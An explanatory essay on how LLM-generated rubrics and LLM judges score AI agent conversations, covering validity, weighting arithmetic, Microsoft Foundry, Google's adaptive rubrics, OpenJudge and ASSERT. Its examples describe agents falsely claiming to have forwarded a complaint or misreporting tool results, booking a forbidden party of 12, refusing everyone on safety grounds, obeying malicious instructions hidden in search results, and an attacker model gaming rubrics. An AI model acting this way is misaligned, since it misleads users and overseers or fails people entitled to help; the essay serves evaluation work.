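# Automatically Generated Rubrics for Judging Agent Dialogues, and Whether They Are Valid

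## What a rubric is, and what makes one valid

A rubric is an explicit set of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers have marked essays with rubrics for decades, and AI developers now use them to score what their systems write and do. The scorer is often a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Increasingly, an LLM writes the criteria too. For example, a developer who has no rubric for a customer-service chatbot can give an LLM the chatbot's instructions and ask for one. Finding out whether the rubric's scores mean anything takes more work than generating it.

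In an invented conversation, a customer tells an online shop's chatbot that her new kettle leaks and that she wants her money back. The chatbot looks up the order, finds that the kettle arrived 34 days ago, and explains that the shop gives refunds for 30 days. She answers that she reported the leak in the first week and heard nothing. The chatbot apologises, offers her a voucher, falsely tells her that it has passed her complaint to a colleague, and closes the conversation.

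The shop's accountant might think the chatbot did well, because it kept to the refund rule and stayed polite. The customer might disagree, because her kettle still leaks and nobody checked whether she had written in time. A manager who reads the logs may mind the false statement most. All three have read the conversation correctly, but they disagree about what matters. Hoeijmakers writes in *Exploring AI with rubrics* (2026) that "there is no single correct rubric for a conversational AI system", since a good answer depends on what the developer wants the system to accomplish.

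The shop's chatbot is an agent, a language model that talks with a user and can use software tools on the user's behalf, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. The system prompt is the agent's standing instructions, which usually include its purpose and rules. The trace is the full record of a run, which contains the messages, the tool calls and their results. In the kettle case, the promise to forward the complaint appears in the messages, but only the full trace shows that no tool call followed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes the trace from the outcome. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. An LLM judge is a language model that scores a conversation or trace against a rubric.

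### Forms of rubric

In education, a rubric in the strict sense lists criteria and describes what weaker and stronger work looks like on each. AI developers use the word more loosely, often for a weighted list of things to check. The word comes from the Latin *rubrica*, red earth, and medieval scribes used red ink to set instructions apart from the main text. Hoeijmakers cites Milo Hillegas's 1912 scale for the quality of school compositions, which have no single correct answer, as an early educational forerunner of the modern rubric.

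*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, borrows from education the distinction between holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics. A holistic rubric gives one overall rating, such as three out of five for the kettle conversation. An analytic rubric gives separate scores for accuracy, tone and effort. An atomic rubric consists of yes/no statements, such as "the agent looked for earlier messages from this customer".

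A single score of three out of five tells the developer little about what to fix. More detailed rubrics show where the fault is and leave the judge less to decide, but somebody has to foresee every item, and a list of thirty small checks can look complete while missing the one that mattered. Each item also has to measure only one thing. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for this kind of scoring, gives "The response is accurate and well-written" as a criterion whose scores are hard to interpret, because a middling score could reflect a problem with either the accuracy or the writing.

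### Choosing, applying, combining

A rubric score comes out of three steps, and any one of them can go wrong while the other two go well.

Someone first chooses the criteria. Anthropic gives the example of an agent handling a frustrated customer's refund. An LLM judge checks whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. Ordinary code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the database records the refund as processed. These criteria are sensible when a refund is due, but in the kettle conversation the last check would fail an agent for following the 30-day rule.

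Next, a judge applies each criterion to the conversation. It may overlook a missing tool call or mistake an apology for an investigation. The score also depends heavily on how the rubric is worded. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that asks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers. A judge using it may give a high mark to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30. In the paper's notation, the score is J(p, x; r), where J is the judge, p the prompt, x the response and r the rubric. Changing r creates a different measuring instrument, even if J stays the same.

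Then someone has to turn the verdicts into one number. Suppose the shop's rubric has five yes/no items: politeness (weight 2), a correct account of the refund rule (3), an offer of some alternative (2), a search for earlier messages (2) and no false statements (1). A common formula adds up the weights of the items passed and divides by the total:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of item i, and sᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The agent passes the first three items and gets 7/10. Raise the weight on false statements from 1 to 6, and the same verdicts give 7/15, or 47%. Require a pass on every item, and the agent fails outright. Anthropic lists weighted, all-or-nothing and hybrid scoring as options without preferring one.

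Experts may also choose poor weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 rubrics that human experts had written for professional and command-line tasks. It compared the weights with votes on which criteria were essential, cast by a panel of five expert personas that a language model had made up from the task instruction. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed the comparison, the less essential criteria had more weight. On average, a response could fail the essential criterion with the lowest weight, satisfy everything else and keep 95% of the score. The reversed weights therefore show a disagreement between the experts and a model, and the experts may sometimes have had the better reasons.

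The accountant, the customer and the manager can argue about those weights without knowing anything about LLM judges. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators debate what to measure separately from how to measure it, partly so that people without technical expertise can take part in the first debate.

### What agreement between judges measures

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same on repetition. If one judge gives the kettle conversation 7/10 today and tomorrow, and a second judge gives it 7/10 as well, the scoring is reliable in this instance. Researchers usually report agreement between judges, and the careful ones correct it for chance with Cohen's kappa:

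κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate that chance would produce. Two judges who each pass 90% of conversations at random will agree 82% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges and found kappa 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement on MT-Bench, a common test set for chatbots.

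Agreement between judges bears only on the second step, applying the criteria. All the judges receive the same list. If the item on false statements were removed from the shop's rubric, ten judges could agree perfectly that the kettle conversation deserves 7/9. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that attains perfect agreement by returning the same verdict whatever it reads. The seven real judges in that study scored 0.945 for stability and 0.319 for responding to changes in the property they were supposed to judge.

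A more capable judge does not fix a question that measures the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines an experiment meant to count the falsehoods asserted by agents working in teams. The judge's question covered any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake was itself counted as asserting a falsehood. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring. Even within the second step, a judge can be consistent and still biased. Two of the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 while showing a severe bias towards answers in a particular position.

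Roy and colleagues compared six methods of producing reusable rubrics, five of which start from pairs of answers that people had ranked. Three judges agreed least when they used rubrics from a method called Auto-Rubric (0.32 on a chance-corrected scale). But those rubrics predicted human preferences best, at 68.7%, and were the hardest to exploit. An attacker model won undeserved high marks in 30% of attempts against them. With rubrics from another method, Inverse CAI, agreement was 0.56 and the attacker succeeded in 52% of attempts. Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to only about 3% of prompts, which may explain some of these results, and the methods differed little in how well they predicted preferences. Even so, the agreement figures would not have shown which of the two methods produced the more robust rubrics.

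Comparing judges with people is a stronger test, but the result depends on the criterion and on which people are chosen. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five LLM judges agreed with three humans 88% as much as the humans agreed with each other on a checkable rubric for task quality, compared with 58% and 66% on two subjective rubrics. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians who rated the same 50 items agreed only moderately (κ = 0.47), and all four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician.

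### Kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Shepard (2016) describes this definition as the consensus in educational and psychological testing. A rubric is therefore valid only for a particular interpretation and use. The shop's five items might work well for finding rude replies but badly for deciding which version of the agent to release. Since the 1970s, testing specialists have also moved away from assigning a separate type of validity to each type of test. They now treat validity as one overall judgement based on different kinds of evidence, and they use the names of the older types as labels for that evidence.

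Content validity concerns whether the criteria cover what matters and leave out what does not. A rubric falls short if, for example, it has no item on the customer's earlier messages or demands a refund in every conversation. Lawshe's content validity ratio measures how far experts agree that a criterion is essential. It is (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2), where nₑ is the number of panellists out of N who call the criterion essential. If four out of five say so about the item on false statements, its ratio is 0.6; if two do, the ratio is negative. A flight-booking test used on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 shows how a criterion can be doubtful. Anthropic reports that the model failed because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy and, in Anthropic's view, a better solution for the user, though the airline might disagree.

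Criterion validity is the extent to which scores track an outside measure, such as user satisfaction or task success. (The "criterion" is the outside measure, not an item in the rubric.) The shop could check whether customers in high-scoring conversations are less likely to write again about the same fault, or it could use their satisfaction ratings. It needs to justify whichever measure it chooses. For example, people may give poor ratings to a correct refusal, and a rubric that tracked those ratings closely would penalise the agent for applying the rule.

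Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the scores. Suppose the shop releases whichever version of its agent scores highest. Because false statements carry a weight of only 1 out of 10, that version could well be one that promises follow-ups and never makes them, and complaints would rise along with scores. In testing theory, such a result counts against validity when it can be traced to a fault in the measure, here the weights. Losing customers who find the 30-day refund period too short would not count against the rubric. Some theorists would exclude consequences from validity altogether, because they see what a score means and what people do with it as separate matters.

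Wallach and colleagues add face validity, which is whether an instrument looks reasonable to a reader. They call it inherently subjective and want other evidence alongside it. Language models write fluent, plausible lists, so a model's rubric will usually pass this test, and passing is very weak evidence that the rubric is valid.

### Where criteria can come from

Whoever writes a rubric, person or model, works from some material, and the material limits what the criteria can cover.

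| Input | What it could supply in the kettle case |
|---|---|
| The agent's purpose (system prompt or description) | The 30-day rule and the tone the shop wants |
| One request | This customer's demand for her money back |
| Reference documents | The warranty, and the law on faulty goods |
| Past conversations | How often the agent promises a follow-up and makes none |
| User feedback | Which replies leave customers dissatisfied |
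| Experts | An experienced support manager's sense of when to bend the rule |

Chen and colleagues describe automated methods for most of these inputs. Some extract a checklist from a user's instruction, and others draw criteria from academic surveys, court judgments, contrasts between preferred and rejected answers, or one user's history. Experts bring knowledge that the other inputs may lack, but writing criteria by hand takes them a lot of work. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues.

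A generated rubric is one that a language model writes. RubricBench, a benchmark built to compare generated rubrics with human-written ones, shows a gap between the two. A generated rubric is purpose-derived if its main input is the agent's system prompt or description, and request-derived if its input is a single user request or task. A request-derived rubric can include details specific to that request, while a purpose-derived one has to work for all of the agent's conversations, so evidence about one kind may not apply to the other.

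An agent's written purpose is an attractive basis for a rubric because it always exists, even for a new agent that has no past conversations or users to give feedback, and whose developer may have no budget for experts. Commercial tools such as Microsoft Foundry can start from that text. Anthropic likewise advises developers to write tests early, while product requirements are still easy to turn into test cases.

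A system prompt gives the developer's view of the job, and the developer wrote it to instruct a model. It can safely omit whatever the model does well unprompted, and it need not rank its rules or describe a half-good answer, but an assessor needs all of that. It covers the customer's interests only as far as the developer thought of them. Criteria can also be too general. AgentEval, one of the six methods that Roy and colleagues audited, starts from a task description, which is close to a purpose but not the same thing. It produced about four criteria per rubric and had the highest agreement between judges of any method in the audit. On the dataset where they examined its coverage, its criteria applied to 82% of prompts, and to prompts from elsewhere about six percentage points more often. Criteria that fit everything this well are probably too generic to capture what is particular to the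 task.

Anthropic observes that two engineers who read the same specification can reach different conclusions about how the agent should handle edge cases. A model that turns the specification into a rubric has to choose one interpretation, and it may not mention the others. For example, the shop's system prompt gives customers 30 days for a refund but doesn't cover a customer who complained in the first week and got no reply, so someone has to decide whether the agent should have looked for her message.

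## Microsoft Foundry: writing a rubric from an agent's instructions

Microsoft Foundry is a cloud platform where companies build, run and test AI agents. It includes a generator that turns an agent's instructions into a weighted rubric, and an LLM judge that applies the rubric to single responses or whole conversations. Microsoft (2026) presented these "rubric evaluators" at its Build conference in June 2026 and revised them in November. *Rubric evaluators (preview)*, which documents the first version, recommends such rubrics as the main measure of an agent's quality and gives enough detail to recompute the scores by hand.

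### What the generator reads

A developer has to supply at least one of three inputs: an agent already registered in Foundry, a pasted system prompt, or reference files such as product documents and guidelines. If the registered agent is a prompt agent, which consists mainly of instructions to a model, Foundry uses those instructions. If it is a hosted agent, which runs the developer's own code, Foundry uses the agent's description.

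The kettle shop's instructions would include the 30-day refund rule, but its description might be a single line about helping customers with their orders. A rubric written from that line could not test whether the agent follows the rule. Microsoft suggests pasting in the system prompt when the registered text does not fully capture what the agent does.

Rubrics written from any of these texts are purpose-derived. Rubrics written from reference files may not be, because the files may describe the agent's field without stating its job. For example, a model given only the shop's warranty could write sensible criteria about faulty goods but none about taking orders or changing delivery dates, which the agent also does.

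Developers can add traces of real conversations to any of these inputs, and Microsoft recommends doing so to ground the rubric in real usage. Foundry does not accept traces alone. Microsoft doesn't explain why, but one good reason is that traces show what an agent did, which may be wrong. If the shop's chatbot regularly promises a follow-up and never makes one, a model given only traces could treat the promise as a normal part of good service. Traces do show what customers ask for, including requests the developer didn't anticipate when writing the instructions.

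### The criteria it writes

Each criterion in the generated rubric has four fields: an identifier, a description of what to measure, a weight, and a switch called "always applicable". The judge scores each criterion from 1 to 5, but no field defines a 2 or a 4, so the judge has to work out much of the scale itself. Microsoft advises developers to make the descriptions more specific about what qualifies for each score.

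A criterion keeps the same identifier when a developer edits it and saves a new version. Developers can therefore easily follow a criterion over time, but they may forget that its wording has changed. In a guide to monitoring agents, Microsoft warns that changing the grading prompt or threshold shifts scores even when the agent behaves the same way.

The generator gives exactly one criterion a weight of 8 to 10 and every other criterion a weight of 1 to 6. Microsoft reserves the high weight for the criterion that most affects the outcome. The rule stops a model from marking everything as very important, which would make the weights useless. But it assumes that every agent has one overriding duty. A pharmacy's chatbot has to find the right medicine and warn about dangerous combinations, and the generator must give at least one of these duties a weight of 6 or less. Developers who notice the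 problem can change the weights afterwards.

Before scoring a criterion, the judge decides whether it applies to the conversation. For example, a criterion about the size of a booking doesn't apply if the user only asks when a restaurant opens. Foundry leaves inapplicable criteria out of the average, so the remaining ones count for more. If the judge wrongly excludes a criterion, even a serious failure on it won't lower the score.

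A criterion marked "always applicable" skips this check. Microsoft uses this setting for a catch-all criterion called general quality, which covers "other important quality factors not already covered by the listed criteria". The judge therefore always has something to score. The catch-all could also make up for gaps in the rubric if the judge thinks of what the generator missed.

### A table for twelve

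Microsoft illustrates all this with a rubric for an agent that takes restaurant reservations. It does not print the agent's instructions or say whether a model wrote the rubric, but the weights follow the generator's rule. The restaurant serves dinner from 17:00 to 22:00, takes parties of up to eight and accepts bookings up to 30 days ahead. The score is the weighted mean of the judge's ratings, divided by 5:

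score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (5 Σ wᵢ)

The symbols mean the same as in the kettle example, except that sᵢ is now a rating from 1 to 5, and the sums run over the applicable criteria. The six weights add up to 31, so the maximum score is 155 points.

Microsoft gives two examples of scored conversations. In one, a user asks for a table for four on Friday at 7:30 pm, and the agent books it. In the other, a user asks for a table for 12 on Saturday, and the agent books it despite the limit of eight.

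| Criterion | Weight | Table for 4 (Microsoft) | Table for 12 (Microsoft) | Table for 12, more lenient judge (author's own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent recognition | 9 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool use | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy enforcement | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Information gathering | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Clear communication | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| General quality | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Points out of 155 | | 146 | 55 | 91 |
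| Score | | 0.942 | 0.355 | 0.587 |

The formula reproduces both of Microsoft's scores. The lowest possible score is 31/155, or 0.2, because the judge cannot rate anything below 1, although Microsoft describes the scale as running from 0 to 1. The default pass mark of 0.5 corresponds to an average rating of 2.5 out of 5.

The last column is a hypothetical example that does not come from Microsoft. It assumes a judge that marks the agent down only for policy, tool use and general quality. The agent could still have understood that the customer wanted a table, collected the details and written a clear confirmation. Full marks on those three criteria raise the total to 91 points, so the agent passes despite making a booking that the restaurant forbids.

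A judge could easily score the conversation this way. Microsoft's judge gave intent recognition a 3 because the agent had not told the customer that the restaurant couldn't take 12 people. But the description of that criterion covers only whether the agent works out what the customer wants (to book, change, cancel or ask) and follows the right procedure without needless questions. Read literally, it has little to do with party size. A very literal judge might also give full marks for tool use, since the agent called the booking tool with the number the customer had asked for. If policy enforcement gets a 1 and every other criterion gets a 5, the score is 135/155, or 0.871.

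The published failure is so clear because the judge counted one mistake against several criteria. It cited the forbidden booking in its reasons for five of the six ratings. General quality was supposed to cover what the other criteria left out, but the judge rated it 1 because the agent broke a core business rule, which policy enforcement already covered. The double counting produced the right verdict here, and a judge that followed the criteria's descriptions more closely would have come closer to passing the agent.

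A weighted average is compensatory, meaning good ratings on some criteria make up for bad ratings on others. When a rating falls from 5 to 1, the score drops by 0.8 times that criterion's share of the total weight. That drop is about 0.13 for policy enforcement (0.8 × 5/31) and about 0.23 for intent recognition. So no single failure can push an otherwise perfect conversation below 0.5. That would take ratings of 1 on criteria worth at least 20 of the 31 weight points.

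Microsoft lets the developer raise the pass mark. A mark of 0.9 would fail the agent whose only fault is the forbidden booking, but it would also fail an agent that obeys every rule and gets a 4 on every criterion, for an overall score of 0.8. The developer could instead raise the weight of policy enforcement, but with the other weights unchanged, it would have to go from 5 to 44 before a 1 on that criterion alone brought the overall score below 0.5.

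The verdict also depends on how Foundry converts ratings to a score. If it mapped a rating of 1 to zero, by subtracting 1 from the weighted mean and dividing by 4, the more lenient judge's ratings would give 0.484 and the agent would fail. These calculations show that a rubric can include the right rule, and the judge can detect that the agent broke it, without any effect on the verdict. They don't show how often this happens in practice.

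### What a diner might want

The most important criterion in the restaurant rubric rewards the agent for pursuing the customer's request "without unnecessary clarification". Which questions are necessary depends on whose interests the judge has in mind. The restaurant can complete a booking with a date, a time, a party size and a contact, the four items the rubric lists under information gathering. A diner with a nut allergy or a wheelchair might also want the agent to ask about dietary or access needs.

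None of the five specific criteria rewards that question. If the judge thinks it unnecessary and lowers intent recognition from 5 to 4, the agent loses 9 points. The rubric does mention checking the details before booking, under clear communication, but that criterion has a weight of only 2. An agent that skips the check therefore loses at most 8 points, even with the lowest rating. By this arithmetic, an agent does better to book without checking than to risk losing one mark on intent recognition for an extra question.

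Microsoft's successful example may contain a case of this. In the judge's account, the agent called the reservation tool and then returned a confirmation, and the judge praised it for taking no unnecessary turns. The judge gave the agent 5 out of 5 for communication, although that criterion includes confirming the details before finalising the reservation.

The specific criteria do not directly cover whether the agent tells the truth about free tables, either. An agent that says the restaurant is full without checking would lose marks for skipping a necessary tool call, but one that checks and then misreports the result might not. Microsoft recommends adding its ready-made evaluators for safety and groundedness (whether the supplied material supports the reply). The groundedness evaluator could catch a false statement about availability if the developer passes it the reservation tool's output,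 but it would not catch a failure to ask about allergies.

The restaurant may have good reasons to leave allergies to its waiters, in which case the agent is right not to ask. Nothing in the rubric suggests that anyone considered this. A judge might raise it under the general quality criterion, but in Microsoft's two examples the judge used that criterion only to repeat points made elsewhere.

Gulf Air, Bahrain's national airline, had a similar difficulty with its own rules. In November 2026 it launched a voice agent and a chat agent that answer managers' questions about its operations. The team generated about 10,000 candidate test questions and ran selections from them, usually 100 at a time. Ahmed AbdulJalil Ebrahim, who described the project to Microsoft, said the questions were meant to test business logic that was hard to express in a system prompt alone. A rubric written from that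 prompt would probably have lacked the same logic. Colleagues who approached the agent differently then found problems the original tests had missed. The account is a customer story on Microsoft's site and gives no before-and-after scores, so it is better evidence that such gaps exist than of how large they are.

Microsoft tells developers to add and remove criteria in the generated rubric, and to run it on a small sample to check whether the scores match their own judgement. *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations* (2026), an article in a Microsoft publication for developers, likewise calls for reusable rubrics that domain experts refine. The preview documentation describes generated rubrics as "a strong baseline", but reports no experiment comparing them with experts' rubrics or with what customers thought.

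Adding a criterion for every omission also has a drawback. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found that judges were usually more lenient about a rule when it was part of a larger set. In one example, an AI system had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, found that this reply broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the reply against the whole rulebook.

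For every model tested, the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Clearer rules and further training of the judge helped, but prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. The effect may be weaker in Foundry, because its judge rates each criterion separately, whereas the melatonin verdict covered a whole rulebook at once.

### When the instructions change

Developers often rewrite system prompts, and Foundry's Agent Optimizer can do it for them. It proposes new versions of an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, scores them, and ranks them. This creates a problem for any rubric generated from the instructions. Suppose one version drops the limit of eight people because diners in the test conversations disliked being turned away. If the developer generates a new rubric from those instructions, the limit disappears from the rubric too, and the booking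 for 12 counts as good service.

Microsoft advises developers to grade every version of the agent against fixed business requirements, and to keep those requirements outside the files that the optimizer can edit. This prevents the standard from drifting along with the agent, but someone has to update it by hand when the job itself changes. If the restaurant starts taking parties of 12, the old rubric will penalise the agent for correctly booking them.

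In the same guide, Microsoft uses ordinary code to check for the most serious mistakes. In its example of an agent that handles refunds, the code fails any version that submits the same refund twice or tells the customer a refund is complete when the records show otherwise. One such failure blocks the release, whatever the other scores are. The restaurant's limit would be at least as easy to check. The code only has to compare the party size in the tool call with eight, so a developer hardly needs an LLM judge for this kind of rule.

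### What other generators read

OpenJudge, a toolkit for building LLM judges, has a rubric generator that needs even less input than Foundry's. It requires only a task description, though the developer can add a usage scenario and sample queries. In its worked example, the input describes an assistant that translates technical documents from English to Chinese, and includes two sample sentences. The model returns four criteria: accuracy, fluency, suitable technical vocabulary and consistent terms. All four are reasonable, but they would suit almost any technical translator. OpenJudge warns that these rubrics may miss what is particular to a field, and recommends them for quick prototypes.

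For serious use, OpenJudge recommends a second generator, which reads answers that people have scored or ranked, ideally 50 to 100 or more. For each labelled example, a model proposes criteria that explain why one answer is better than another, and the system merges similar criteria into a short list. The method comes from Auto-Rubric, whose rubrics predicted human preferences best in the audit by Roy and colleagues.

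Rubrics generated from labelled data can pick up things that nobody wrote in a task description, including the labellers' tastes. In OpenJudge's example, the labelled data gives low scores to very short explanations of code, and the generator turns this into a criterion that favours additional context or examples. The judge later takes a point off a new explanation for lacking these extras, even though it calls the explanation accurate. This deduction is a fault if the readers didn't want the extras.

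Google's system writes a new rubric for each case. Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* lists several of these "adaptive" rubrics, which differ in what the model reads before writing the criteria. For general quality, it reads only the prompt, so the rubric is request-derived. For an agent's final response, it reads the developer's instructions, the available tools and the user's prompt. To score task success over a whole conversation, the system first extracts the user's goals from the conversation. It then writes criteria based on those goals and the agent's instructions and tool definitions, and checks the agent's responses against the criteria. The score is the share of criteria the agent passes.

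If a diner mentions a wheelchair, this method can produce a criterion about access even if the restaurant's instructions don't mention it. It is less likely to produce one about an allergy that the diner doesn't think to mention. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, so two conversations that both score 0.8 may have been judged on quite different things. The score is the share of criteria passed, which means that meeting some criteria can offset failing another. An agent that breaks a booking rule but meets the other five criteria gets 0.83.

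Google's task success metric is based mainly on outcomes and confirmations in the agent's responses, and less on tool calls. In the kettle conversation, the agent said that it had passed the complaint to a colleague, and that statement might count as evidence of success under this metric. A developer would need at least one of Google's separate metrics for tool use and unsupported claims to find out that the agent hadn't passed the complaint on.

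### The November revision

On 18 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a new set of rubric evaluators for Foundry. The announcement describes several problems that companies had with weighted ratings from 1 to 5. Teams spent time setting weights for 10 to 20 criteria before they could run a first test, and the effective weights shifted anyway whenever the judge marked a criterion as inapplicable. Good ratings on some criteria could also hide a failure to meet a requirement for release, which Microsoft calls "compensation masking". In the booking for 12, for example, good ratings for understanding and communication hide a broken rule.

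Weights, on a scale from 1 to 10, are now optional. The ratings from 1 to 5, the overall score between 0 and 1, and the applicability check remain available. The preview documentation's rule that exactly one criterion gets a weight of 8 or more cannot apply to rubrics without weights.

Even without weights, high ratings on some criteria can compensate for low ratings on others. If all six restaurant criteria count equally, the more lenient judge's ratings for the booking for 12 average 3. Dividing by 5 as before gives the agent 0.6 by the author's calculation, slightly more than it got with weights.

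The new pass/fail checklist does prevent compensation, because the judge answers yes or no for each criterion and the agent has to pass every one that applies. An agent that books a table for 12 fails even if it is polite.

A checklist has its own weaknesses. An agent that asks one needless question gets the same overall fail as one that makes the forbidden booking. The judge's mistakes also add up. If a judge wrongly fails good conduct on 5% of checks, and these errors are independent, a flawless conversation will pass a list of 10 checks about 60% of the time and a list of 20 only 36%. The applicability check also becomes more important, because one wrong "not applicable" can turn a failure into a pass.

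In the same month, Microsoft added a judge model that suits questions with a few fixed answers. *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) says the model returns a probability for every possible answer. A developer could use these probabilities to send doubtful cases to a person, but not to find out whether they should have asked a different question.

Another addition, the task-level rubric, is based on people's comments on real conversations. Microsoft's *Turn Human Feedback into a Reusable Quality Bar for AI Agents* (2026) describes a team that reviewed 50 of the 10,000 conversations its agent handled in a week. Reviewers can rate a conversation, tag it, comment on it, or write what the agent should have said. A model then uses the conversation and the annotations to write criteria for that one test case. Foundry keeps the reviewer's preferred answer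 word for word and scores it separately, so the model does not paraphrase it into a criterion.

In Microsoft's example, a reviewer notes that an agent explained how to request a refund but left out the 30-day deadline. The model turns this comment into a criterion: "The response must state that refund requests must be submitted within 30 days." The comment applied to one reply, but the criterion can be used to test future versions of the agent.

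It also goes a little further than the comment. A better agent might see that the customer is well within the deadline and issue the refund immediately. The customer would no longer need to know the deadline, but the agent would fail this criterion. Microsoft tells developers to review the generated criteria before using them, and someone who knows the shop would have a fair chance of catching this problem.

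Task-level rubrics can add knowledge that the agent's instructions lack. For example, a reviewer may notice that nobody asked about an allergy. However, each rubric covers only the scenario it came from. If none of the 50 reviewed conversations includes someone in a wheelchair, they are unlikely to lead to a criterion about access.

Microsoft also moved safety into separate rubrics, which report one result for what the agent must not do and another for what it should do. In Microsoft's example, a reservation agent must not disclose another customer's personal data, but it should help people with legitimate bookings and account recovery. An agent that turned everyone away would score perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second, and a single average could hide this. The safety rubrics build on ASSERT, a method for deriving permitted and forbidden behaviours from a written specification.

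## ASSERT: from a written specification to permitted and forbidden behaviour

ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing) is an open-source tool that Microsoft released on 2 June 2026, at the same conference where it presented Foundry's rubric evaluators. A developer describes in ordinary language how an AI system should or shouldn't behave. Language models then turn the description into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, write test conversations and judge the results. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) presents ASSERT as the safety-focused tool for development and Foundry's rubrics as the way to measure quality in production.

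General scores for helpfulness or toxicity don't test what a company expects of its own agent. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* points out that a support agent may have to escalate likely fraud, and that it can do well on general scores without ever doing so. ASSERT provides the strongest support for generating criteria from written intent, because models work on the text at length before they write any tests and Microsoft has compared parts of the result with human judgement.

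ASSERT takes two texts as input. One describes what the agent does, whom it serves and which tools it can use, much as a system prompt would. The other describes the behaviour to test. In Microsoft's main example, a travel planner, the second text is almost entirely a list of things that could go wrong. ASSERT's criteria are therefore purpose-derived, but a person has already directed the model to particular risks.

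### Deciding what counts

Suppose a travel company wants to know whether its planning agent stereotypes people. If the agent suggests a cruise to a couple in their seventies, it may be stereotyping them, or they may have asked for a holiday without much walking. Someone has to decide which replies qualify as stereotypes before counting them. This step, called systematisation, narrows a broad idea to an explicit definition and connects it with things people can observe.

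Wallach and colleagues base their account of this step on a framework by Robert Adcock and David Collier, which has four levels. The first is the background concept, for example everything people might mean by "stereotyping". Systematisation turns this into a specific definition, which is the second level. Evaluators use the definition to build instruments, such as a judge's instructions and the rule for adding up its verdicts, and these instruments produce the measurements.

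Wallach and colleagues object that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. In two widely used tests for stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. If the definition is explicit, people can challenge it. Disabled readers might notice that a list of ways to demean people omits calling disabled people "inspirational", a gap they could hardly find from the scores.

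Experts need a lot of time to write such definitions. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests two ways of giving part of the work to a language model. (Wallach co-wrote the paper and also contributed to ASSERT.) The direct method uses a single prompt containing the concept, the required format and the standards for a good definition. The multi-agent method starts with a survey of the literature. The model then plays a panel of experts who propose examples over several rounds, while a moderator merges their suggestions. Finally, one agent drafts the definition and another criticises it until the draft improves.

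The output is a set of patterns, which are phrases with blanks. Each pattern comes with the values that can fill each blank, definitions of the key terms and the theories behind it. For the travel planner, a pattern might read "advice that assumes a PREFERENCE because the traveller belongs to a GROUP", and the values for GROUP might include age and religion. A judge can check a reply against each value in turn.

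Agarwal and colleagues tried both methods on hate-based rhetoric and on digital empathy, which is the empathy people perceive in conversations with AI. One expert assessed each concept, spending about 15 hours on it and giving scores from 1 to 5. The multi-agent method got 1 for clarity on both concepts, while the direct method got 1 for hate-based rhetoric and 4 for empathy. Definitions that the team extracted from earlier papers got 1 and 2, though those papers were not written for this format. The main advantage of the multi-agent method was that it left a record readers can use to trace why a category is there.

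The generated definitions were often inconsistent. In one, "gender" covered women, men and non-binary people, while "gender identity" covered transgender, non-binary and gender-diverse groups, so a remark about non-binary people fitted both. Another counted text as emotional support if it contained phrases such as "here for you" or the word "understand", which would include "I don't understand your problem". The scores come from only two experts, both co-authors of the paper, and the team did not test whether judges perform better with these definitions.

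### Permitted and forbidden

ASSERT follows the multi-agent method and adds a step that converts the definition into a taxonomy, a list of behaviours labelled as permitted or forbidden. The developer can edit this list before any tests run. ASSERT's best-practices guide recommends checking it for overlaps, unclear boundaries and missing categories.

The taxonomy can include permitted behaviours that the developer's description doesn't mention. In one of the guide's examples, the description of self-harm covers only content that promotes it, encourages it or explains how to do it. The taxonomy forbids encouragement and instructions, but it also permits education about prevention and replies that help someone in a crisis. An agent that refused to discuss self-harm at all would avoid the content the developer described, but it would fail people who need the permitted kinds of help.

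The travel planner's taxonomy seems instead to have lost one of the failures in the description. The description lists six: using the wrong tools, breaking the budget, inventing details, stereotyping, obeying malicious instructions hidden in search results, and agreeing with bad plans. The taxonomy on ASSERT's project page has one permitted behaviour (valid planning within a budget) and five forbidden ones, which don't include stereotyping.

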